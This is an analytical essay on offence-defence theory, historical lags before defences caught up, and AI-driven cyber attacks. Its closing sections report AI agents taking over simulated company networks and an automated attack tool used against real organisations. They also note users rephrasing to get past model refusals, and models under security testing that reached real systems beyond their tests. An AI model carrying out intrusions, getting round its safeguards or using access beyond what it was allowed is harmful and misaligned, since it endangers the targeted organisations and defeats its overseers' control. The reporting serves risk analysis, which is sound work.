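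Whether nuclear weapons favour attack or defence depends on which meaning is used. No city has a reliable defence against a large missile attack, so attack has a clear advantage if the measure is whether the weapon gets through. But an attacker gains nothing if its own cities are destroyed in retaliation. Jervis treats this result as equivalent to an advantage for defence, and Van Evera thinks nuclear weapons have made conquest among great powers virtually impossible. An unstoppable weapon can therefore protect the existing order. For the political half of Needham's claim to hold, the crossbow must have had roughly this effect.

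Glaser and Kaufmann address the vagueness Levy identified by giving the offence-defence balance a single meaning, a ratio, but the numbers needed to calculate it are still hard to get. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that published estimates of the cost of an attack differ by a factor of a million even in computing, where one might expect good records.

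Lieber's broader objection is that technology rarely decides the balance. He studied railways, the improved artillery and small arms of the late nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons, and argued that their effects were seldom as clear as the theory requires and seldom drove leaders' decisions about war. Railways, for example, helped defenders in 1914, but Prussia had used them to gather its armies quickly for the attacks of 1866 and 1870.

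Van Evera can accept much of this, because his version of the balance includes geography, alliances and the loyalty of the population. But that breadth means we can learn little from it about any particular weapon. When Britain stopped acting as a counterweight in the 1860s, conquest on the continent became easier even though rifles were getting better at stopping attacks. A historian who looked only at wars and borders might have wrongly concluded that the rifle made conquest easier.

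Stephen Biddle emphasises how armies use what they have. In March 1918, after more than three years of deadlock, German troops broke through the British lines with very few tanks. They relied on short, accurate bombardments and small groups of infantry that moved from cover to cover. Most of the equipment was not new. If methods can change the result this much, a ratio calculated from weapons alone will often be wrong.

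The usual reply is to assume that both sides use their forces as well as possible. This keeps leaders' blunders out of the measure, so a theorist can say that defence had the advantage in 1914 even though generals kept attacking. The assumption works less well for a new technology, because nobody yet knows the best way to use it. Crossbowmen, for example, could not benefit from the Tang drill of shooting in turn until somebody had thought of it.

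Another problem is that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, a seemingly defensive weapon, to protect its advancing troops.

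Jervis replied that some weapons are easy to classify, though others are hard. A fort can't invade anybody, and heavy mobile guns are more useful to an army that has to break through fortifications than to one that sits behind them. His test was whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for defence, even if it can serve both. The crossbow is mostly hard to classify even by this test, because its effect depended on where the crossbowman was standing. Software that finds vulnerabilities is similar, because an attacker and a defender can run the same program on the same code, one to exploit the flaws and the other to fix them.

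### Cyber conflict as a contest between organisations

Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that the balance exists only between particular opponents with particular skills and technologies. Many analysts believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but Slayton thinks this claim is too general to be right or wrong. She subtracts the cost of an operation from its value for each side.

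This can lead to a very different conclusion from a ratio of costs. Suppose a company spends $1 million protecting a design that is worth $50 million to a thief, and stealing it would cost the thief $3 million. The cost ratio of 3 favours the company, but the thief would still make a profit of $47 million, so the company should expect someone to try.

Her main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. She estimates that the operation very likely cost the attackers much more than the defence cost Iran. But both sides probably valued success at around a hundred times the cost, so the difference in cost may hardly have mattered to them. She also argues that attackers lose some of their advantage when they want a precise physical effect, because they have to understand the machinery as well as the network.

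Her explanation is mainly about skill. Attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and because breaking in is a simpler goal than keeping everyone out. In her policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, she adds that attack and defence both get harder as systems become more complex, and that they need similar skills, so an organisation that gets better at managing complex technology improves at both.

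Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed the article for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier and doubted that offence-defence theory was a sound basis for the analysis. He agreed that the skill of security professionals is the variable that matters. His criticism of the case is fair, since few attackers have the resources of the states behind Stuxnet. But Slayton's argument doesn't depend on Stuxnet being typical. It implies that the balance will be different for a criminal gang attacking a small hospital, and one expensive operation is enough to show that attack isn't always cheap.

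Long (2017) similarly concludes that the relative ease of attack and defence in military cyber operations varies with the target. Lohn goes further and doubts that defining a single cyber balance is possible or even desirable. People use the term for spending, damage, coercion and inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords, and a change could improve one of these while making another worse.

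### Applying the theory to one new capability

Van Evera's version of offence-defence theory is the least suitable for judging a single invention. It combines weapons, geography, alliances and social order, so one new weapon could matter a great deal in certain fights and barely change the overall balance. Sorting inventions into offensive and defensive ones is not much better, because many are both.

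Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is usable if treated as a comparison. For a particular attacker, defender and goal, one estimates what success cost before the new capability and what it costs now that both sides can use it. Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* takes a similar approach to drones in the defence of Taiwan. It concludes that drones could help Taiwan by wearing down an invasion force and disrupting its supplies, but only if Taiwan can make enough of them cheaply, learn to fight with them and counter China's own. A fair answer about a new capability will usually include conditions like these.

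The ratio needs some changes for computing and biology. A hacker or someone releasing a pathogen takes no territory, so the analyst has to name another goal, such as stealing a file or keeping a hospital offline for a week. Slayton's measure, value minus cost, is also worth adding, because someone who gains nothing from an attack has little reason to launch it, even if it is cheap. The defender's spending should include that of everyone who has to act, since a patch that costs its maker little may be expensive for thousands of customers to install.

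The theory's predictions about war apply less well to cyber and biology than its measure does. Jervis's argument depends on two sides that can each attack the other, and on the fear this creates. A ransomware gang does not attack a hospital out of fear, because the hospital does not threaten it. The only part of the argument that clearly applies to criminals is the temptation to attack when attacking is easy. States that spy on and sabotage each other's networks are closer to the original case.

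Lohn advises asking how AI shifts the balance, which is a more manageable question than which side it leaves ahead. If AI halves the cost of a successful break-in while the defender's costs stay the same, the ratio of attacker's to defender's costs halves whether it started at 10 or at 1. Whether defenders are then in serious trouble depends on the starting point, which is often unknown, and on how quickly they can cut their own costs. The balance can also depend on how much each side invests. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* uses simple models in which growing investment by both sides favours attack at first and defence later, so a ratio measured soon after a new capability appears may not last.

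## How long past advantages for attackers have lasted

Defenders have usually found an answer to a new means of attack, after anywhere from a few months to a century or more. Comparing these adaptation lags requires measuring each from when the attack began to succeed regularly, which may be long after its invention, to when most of the defenders who needed an answer had one. Nobody can date either point well for the Chinese crossbow, but the records are much better for siege cannon, submarines, bombers and nuclear missiles.

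### Siege cannon against high walls

Europeans had guns by the 1320s, but for about a century the guns did little damage to walls. When the English besieged Berwick in 1333, their guns knocked down houses and churches inside the town, but the defenders held out until food ran short. At Rouen in 1418–19 the English had many large guns and still needed nearly six months to starve the town into surrender.

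Rogers argues that an "artillery revolution" followed in the 1420s to 1440s, after several improvements came together. Around 1400 the barrel of a large gun was only 1 to 1.5 times as long as the ball was wide. By 1430 it was at least three times as long, so the powder pushed the ball for longer and made it fly faster. Gunners also no longer had to seal each ball in with wet mud and wait for it to dry. Under the old method, a gunner from Metz who fired three times in one day had to make a pilgrimage to Rome, because people thought the devil had helped him. Gunpowder in grains burned faster than loose powder, and cheaper iron helped cut the price of cannon by about a third.

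Sieges became much shorter. Harfleur, in Normandy, held out for more than three months in 1440 but only 17 days in 1449. At Blaye in 1451, French guns brought down much of the town wall in five days. The Florentine historian Guicciardini later wrote that states fell whenever they lost the open country.

Some historians deny that cannon changed the balance. Rogers replies that people at the time thought cannon had changed it, and the siege lengths support him. English garrisons in Normandy were short of men and money by 1449, which may explain some of the quick surrenders there. But towns in Guienne, in the south-west, fell quickly too, even though the people there favoured the English.

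The lasting answer to cannon was a new kind of fortress, with low, thick banks of earth instead of high stone walls. The banks were sunk behind a ditch so that gunners had little to aim at. Angled bastions stuck out from the corners and let defenders shoot along the face of every wall. Rogers dates the rise of these forts to the 1520s to 1540s, about a century after cannon began to succeed.

People had started designing forts against artillery at about the time the guns were most effective, but the lag was still long because each town had to rebuild its own defences at great expense. Siena, in Tuscany, spent so much on new fortifications in the 1550s that it had little left for troops, and it surrendered in 1555 with many of the works unfinished. The new forts came too late for Granada, whose strongholds had held out against earlier Christian kings for centuries. Ferdinand and Isabella of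 Spain took them with some 180 guns between 1482 and 1492.

### Submarines against merchant shipping

Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917, sinking merchant ships without warning. In April the Allies and neutral countries lost more than 800,000 tons of shipping. The solution was to sail merchant ships together in convoys, protected by warships. Navies had used convoys for centuries, but the British Admiralty had resisted them, partly because it thought it had too few escorts. It had published figures showing about 2,500 ships arriving in British ports each week, but these included small coastal vessels. Only about 140 were ocean-going ships, few enough to escort.

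A submarine can see a convoy from only slightly further away than it can see a single ship. Gathering 30 ships into one group therefore leaves most of the ocean empty, and a submarine that finds the group has to approach the escorts. Britain began trial convoys in May 1917 and used them for most ocean traffic by the autumn. By the end of the year, monthly losses were less than half of April's. The lag was about eight months, or about two and a half years counting from Germany's first, more limited campaign in 1915.

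The Allies used convoys from the start of the Second World War, so from 1940 German submarines attacked in groups, at night and on the surface, where the escorts' underwater sound detectors could not find them. They did best in the middle of the Atlantic, beyond the range of most aircraft. The Allies responded with better radar, long-range aircraft, small aircraft carriers, more escorts and codebreaking. In May 1943 Germany lost about 40 submarines and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic. This second lag was about three years.

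Defenders did not always use an effective defence as soon as it was available. When German submarines reached the American east coast in January 1942, the United States already knew about convoys but did not organise them along that coast until May. Japan introduced a general convoy system only in late 1943, with too few escorts, and American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost in the war. Submarines had an advantage against Britain for months in 1917, and against Japan until the end of the Second World War.

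### Bombers before and after radar

In November 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This fear was reasonable at the time, because defenders learned of a raid when somebody saw or heard it, and by then fighters might not have time to climb high enough to meet it. Keeping fighters in the air all day would have worn out the pilots and machines.

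British engineers showed in February 1935 that they could detect an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected. By the start of the war in 1939, a chain of radar stations covered Britain's east and south coasts and could detect high-flying aircraft at around 100 miles. Telephone lines carried the stations' reports to control rooms, where staff directed the fighters. In the summer of 1940 this system made German losses in daylight raids so heavy that Germany turned mainly to bombing at night.

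The lag for daylight bombing was about eight years, counting from Baldwin's speech. It may have been shorter, because few bombers in 1932 could have done what he feared. At night the fighters could not see their targets, and German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. Fighters with onboard radar began to have some success in spring 1941, but the raids ended largely because Germany needed its aircraft for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

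The contest between bombers and air defences continued after the introduction of radar. American bombers flew deep into Germany in 1943 without fighter escorts, and lost 60 of about 290 aircraft in a single raid on Schweinfurt that October. Early in 1944, fighters with enough range to escort the bombers all the way made such raids practical again.

None of these defences had to stop most of the bombers on any one raid. If a defence shoots down 10% of the bombers on each raid, only about 35% are left after ten raids, and few air forces can sustain such losses. A missile makes only one flight, so the same defence would let 90 out of 100 missiles through.

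### Nuclear missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union had operational intercontinental ballistic missiles by 1959. No country has yet built a reliable defence against a large attack with them, so the attacker's advantage has lasted about 67 years.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that American defences have a low capability even against North Korea and will probably still have one in 15 years. Each stage of a missile's flight presents a different problem. A rocket launched from North Korea burns for three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be close to the launch site to reach it in time. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Light decoys travel along with it because there is no air to slow them, and the defence has to work out which object to hit. After the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, it reaches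 its target in less than a minute, so interceptors must already be near the place under attack.

Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, put American spending on missile defence at more than $500 billion over about seven decades, so lack of effort does not explain the attacker's lasting advantage. They see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. Lamb and Grego also led the physicists' study, so the two works are not independent, but the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) also suggests that missile defence remains difficult. It estimates that a system like Golden Dome, which President Trump has ordered, would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

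A full-scale attack from a country like Russia or China would overwhelm even that system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. The system's most expensive part, a $743 billion set of 7,800 satellites, could destroy up to ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time. That is about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles, and an attacker could exceed the limit by launching an eleventh. The general in charge of Golden Dome says that outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about its design, which is largely secret.

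Some of the delay was deliberate. From 1972 to 2002, a treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, only limited missile defences, because each side's defences could prompt the other to build more missiles. But the physical problems remain 24 years after the treaty ended.

Cities have relied instead on the threat of retaliation, which existed almost as soon as the missiles did because both superpowers had them. This threat deters only attackers who can be identified and who have something to lose.

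### The lags compared

The dates in the table are approximate, and "widespread" refers to the defenders in that row, not to the whole world.

| Means of attack | Regularly effective from | Main answer | Answer widespread by | Adaptation lag | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege cannon against high walls | 1420s–1440s | Low, angled earthwork forts | 1520s–1540s | About 100 years | Strongholds and small states lost; towns had to rebuild their walls |
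| German submarines, First World War | February 1917 | Convoys | Autumn 1917 | About 8 months | About 5 million tons of shipping |
| German submarines, Second World War | Mid-1940 | Radar, aircraft, more escorts, codebreaking | May 1943 | About 3 years | Most of the roughly 3,500 merchant ships lost in the Atlantic |
| Daylight bombers against Britain | About 1932 | Radar and directed fighters | Summer 1940 | About 8 years | A national warning and fighter system |
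| Night bombers against Britain | September 1940 | Fighters carrying radar | Spring 1941, in part | About 8 months | More than 40,000 civilians killed |
| Nuclear missiles, answered by interception | 1959 | None against a large attack | – | 67 years so far | More than $500 billion in American spending on missile defence |

The average of these lags would be a poor forecast. These cases are famous because the attackers' advantage was large and mattered. Many other new weapons must have failed or met a good defence within weeks, but few books are written about them, so long-lasting advantages look more common than they are.

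Other biases make attackers' advantages look shorter than they were. People prefer to tell stories about weapons in which the countermeasure works. Histories of adaptation are also mostly about defenders who survived long enough to adapt. Granada fell before it could build the new forts, so a table of lags based only on states that built them would leave it out.

The starting date can also greatly change the length of a lag. The lag for cannon would double to about 200 years if it were counted from the first European guns instead of the first effective ones.

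### Tabarrok's case for stability

Looking at long-run totals avoids having to choose famous cases. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) graphs deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, despite the arrival of machine guns, tanks and aircraft. He argues that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance therefore has a heavy burden of proof.

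He makes the same argument about computing and biology. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. American military spending on cyber security grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he considers roughly in line with growth in the economy and in the share of it that is online. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

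His explanation is that attackers are usually defenders too. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier may not give anyone much more power overall. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he adds that spending adjusts. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than its carriers were worth.

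The main weakness is that deaths are a poor measure of whether attack or defence has the advantage. In the First World War defence had the advantage on land, and the death toll was enormous because neither side could break through. A rise in deaths can therefore accompany a shift towards defence as easily as a shift towards attack. Ben Stewart makes a similar objection in the comments on Tabarrok's post, and gives castles and cannon as an example of technology that did change the balance. A flat trend over six centuries is also compatible with attackers having the advantage for one of those centuries, which would be long enough for a state such as Granada to fall.

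Other commenters questioned whether the past is a good guide. Gwern, a writer on technology, pointed out that the graph can't show a full-scale nuclear war, because none has happened. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, noted that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon isn't also trying to defend anything. Tabarrok's explanation applies to states and perhaps to criminal gangs, but not to a person who is willing to die.

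Even between states, the need to defend as well as attack may not cancel the effect of a new weapon. *You Don’t Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* multiplies the cost ratio for one country attacking another by the ratio for the reverse attack. If each ratio is 3, the product is 9. If both countries then acquire a weapon that halves each ratio to 1.5, the product falls to 2.25. Neither country has gained an advantage over the other, as Tabarrok would expect, but each now has more reason to fear an attack.

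If attack and defence speed up equally, neither side gains, but a commenter called finm pointed out that part of adapting a defence may take a fixed time. Suppose attackers need 100 days to exploit a weakness, and defenders need 30 days to design an answer and 10 to install it. The defenders finish 60 days early. If everything except installation becomes 100 times faster, the attackers need one day and the defenders need 10.3, so the defenders are exposed for 9.3 days.

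Tabarrok's data are a good reason to doubt that every dramatic technology gives attackers a permanent advantage. They provide much less evidence about temporary advantages. His theory of adjustment also assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists, and 67 years of spending has not produced one for nuclear missiles.

### What happens when both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain how the balance between attack and defence could shift even if both sides get the same improvement. Their first example is an invasion. The defender has to spread its troops along a border, while the attacker can concentrate at a few points, but only so many troops can usefully fight in one place.

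The example has ten possible points of attack, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Each side can use at most one division at each point. If each side has one division in total, the defender has a tenth of a division at every point. The attacker sends its whole division to one point, loses 0.2 divisions and gets 0.8 through. With two or three divisions on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender is now strong enough at every point. Adding troops to both sides therefore helps the attacker exploit gaps at first, but eventually lets the defender close them.

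The same can happen with software vulnerabilities. As a simple illustration, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average the attacker finds 100*p* flaws, and the defender has missed a share 1 − *p* of those, which leaves:

usable flaws = 100*p*(1 − *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Found by the attacker | Of these, also found by the defender | Left for the attacker to use |
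|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98 | 1 |

At first, better search tools mostly help the attacker, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. The attacker's advantage is greatest when each side finds half of them. Beyond that, it shrinks because the defender finds most of the flaws the attacker could use. But the defender is no better off when each side finds 90% of the flaws than when each finds 10%. If one flaw is enough to break in, each side has to find about 99% of them before the attacker can expect to have fewer than one that the defender missed.

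The illustration assumes that the two searches are independent and that the defender repairs flaws as soon as it finds them. If both sides used similar tools and tended to find the same flaws, the attacker would have fewer left to use. Slow repairs would leave it with more. The illustration also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, programmers add them whenever they change the code, so a defender might never reach 99%.

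The outcome also depends on whether both sides improve equally. If the attacker's chance of finding a flaw rises to 0.5 while the defender's stays at 0.1, the attacker has 45 usable flaws. If the chances are reversed, the attacker has 5. Adopting better tools before the other side does can therefore matter more than how good both sides are at finding flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defence probably never reaches the stage at which more investment helps the defender. In their example, a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of success. If every missile that gets through hits the ship, then on average two out of ten missiles hit, and 20 out of 100. Firing two interceptors at each missile would reduce the 20 hits to four but double the cost. The ship also can't fire an unlimited number of interceptors, because they would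 get in each other's way.

Even these figures are too optimistic for nuclear missiles. They assume that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that works on one may work on all of them. A single warhead that gets through could also destroy a city.

### Why some advantages last

Large nuclear missile attacks are the only ones in the table that defenders still can't stop, mainly because physics favours the attacker. The bomber looked unstoppable in 1932 mainly because defenders lacked warning, which radar could supply. Defenders already have warning of missile attacks, but they would have to hit many fast objects among decoys within minutes. When people say that an attack can't be stopped, it helps to ask whether they mean that nobody has built a defence yet or that known physics makes one very hard to build.

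If a defence is possible, the time needed to put it in place depends mostly on how much people have to change. Convoys spread in months because they used existing ships and one navy could order them. Britain's radar chain took about five years from the first demonstration to its first major test, even with government funding. The new forts took about a century to spread because thousands of towns and lords had to pay for their own, and each fort took years to build. A defence that one organisation can install for everyone will usually spread faster than one that every potential victim has to buy.

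The danger of a lag also depends on how quickly the damage becomes unbearable. In April 1917 the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Jellicoe, told an American admiral that Britain could not go on if the losses continued, and both men expected the limit to come in about November. That estimate may have been too pessimistic, but if it was right, convoys became widespread only weeks before Britain would have had to give in, even though the eight-month lag was one of the shortest in the table. A nuclear attack could do far more damage in an hour, so a defence that became effective eight months after the first missiles landed would do almost nothing for the cities they hit.

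## What AI has added to cyber attack

The adaptation lag for cyber attacks that AI largely carries out probably began in 2026. In April an AI model became the first to complete a British government test that simulates the takeover of a company network, and by August criminals were using AI-driven tools against real organisations. The test results have since become alarming, but the recorded damage is still fairly small.

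### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually starts by choosing a target and finding out which of its computers and services are reachable from outside. The intruder then gets in through a vulnerability (a flaw in the software), a stolen password or an employee who falls for a trick. The first machine reached is rarely the valuable one, so the intruder looks for accounts with more authority and moves from machine to machine. The theft, ransom demand or sabotage follows. Throughout, the intruder has to avoid notice, or at least finish before anyone responds.

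Skilled people can do all of this, but it is slow, because much of the work is searching, failing and trying again. AI agents are well suited to such work. An agent is a language model that can run programs and use the results to choose its next step. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that attackers' agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn at once from their failures and cost little to run at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

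The tool that has caused most concern is ARTEX, a program that connects to a language model and directs it through an attack. Its developer released it publicly in the summer of 2026 as a security testing tool. According to a November FBI alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), ARTEX automates several stages of an attack, from first examining a target to stealing data. In some cases attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access, meaning control of an account with wide authority, in under three hours.

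AI has changed the start and end of an attack less than the middle. People still pick the targets and supervise the work, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a second FBI notice in December. Attackers also still have to turn stolen data into money or intelligence, and breaking in faster doesn't make this much easier.

### How much skill an attacker needs

RAND, an American research institute, has tested how far AI can replace an attacker's own skill. In its first study, participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Their improvement with AI over other tools was not statistically significant. Almost nobody, even among participants with some security background, solved the harder challenges.

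In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no real security knowledge, and they intervened only to deal with stalled programs.

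Some of this improvement came from better models, but the change from chatbot to agent probably mattered too. A user may fail to carry out a step that a chatbot explains, but an agent carries it out itself. Someone attacking these practice systems only had to know how to install Claude Code, whereas a Han crossbowman still had to be strong.

The practice systems were built to be vulnerable, and nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched real systems, or will be able to very soon. They add that tests that cover only attack leave out any help AI gives defenders.

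### Tests on simulated networks

The best evidence about what AI can do without a person's help comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. A full attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test covers what an attacker does after getting in.

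AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

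AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck. But the later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

These targets were fairly easy because they had no active defenders and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say in April whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

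Zero Energy, the range that AISI reported on in December, was a harder test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automatic protection software on individual computers.

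The builders of the earlier ranges had left a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no such path, so a model could win only by finding a weakness that the builders had missed. The models had a network connection but no login details, and their single goal was to gain administrative control of the research section.

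OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The table gives AISI's results on all three ranges.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Progress, or median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
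| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the UK's hardest cyber test range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

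The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20. Even 78% would be a large advance on April, when the best model finished a much easier range in three attempts out of ten.

How the models succeeded may matter as much as how often. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. A model that can do its own research may find a way into a network whose owners have fixed the known flaws, where a model that only repeats known attacks would be of little use.

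Another evaluator, Irregular, found a similar jump between models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The newer model still failed more than 60% of these challenges, so its perfect score on Zero Energy doesn't mean it can break into every system.

AISI has also estimated how quickly models are improving. It measures the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI's tasks were too easy to show by how much, because only six took eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly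 all of those.

### How far the Zero Energy result applies

AISI intended the models in Zero Energy to take over the outward-facing machines before they could reach protected internal services, but a mistake in the network setup let them skip this step. It isn't clear how often they would have succeeded without the mistake. The result is therefore better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in.

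The lack of active defenders is probably a bigger limitation. Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to alerts. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice the intrusion and disconnect a machine. But many small organisations have nobody watching at night, and some have nobody watching at all.

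AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attack needs many requests, so Astra's refusal rate would be a serious obstacle, although a determined user can rephrase and try again. Safeguards also do nothing to stop misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the maker's control.

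Real networks could be harder or easier to attack than the test range, because some of the other conditions differ. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The range also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. But it also lacked the careless employees and forgotten old machines that often help intruders. Zorz adds that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on the models' results.

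AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI says a model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tested something close to the second ability, but one simulated company can't show that a model has the first.

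### Attacks on real organisations

The first well-documented case of AI doing most of the work in a spying campaign dates from September 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model's output also contained errors that a human spy would be unlikely to make, such as listing login details that did not work.

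By the following autumn, criminals as well as governments could carry out such attacks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both were using ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks. The FBI's alert, as reprinted by Hays Post, gives two examples. Attackers looking for money took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others compromised customers of a backup service, which led to attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. The FBI doesn't say how many succeeded.

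The best-known victim is the European Commission, which noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming the tool, but Politico reported that the EU's response team had identified it as ARTEX. Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

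Some of that disruption may have come from the defence. The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, and *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commission had restored most of them by 19 November. Going offline presumably did less harm than letting the attackers continue, but the loss of service still counts as harm from the attack.

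People can easily blame AI for more than it has done. In mid-November, just as the FBI published its alert, a series of failures affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) found no evidence that ARTEX had caused any of the outages, and several had ordinary technical explanations.

AI companies have also caused intrusions by accident. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Although these models can do original research, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

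### How many attacks there have been

Nobody has published a reliable count of AI-enabled attacks or of the money lost to them. The FBI's December notice includes no victims' names and no number of incidents. ThreatRoundup reports that CISA, the US cyber security agency, has responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure, but gives no total.

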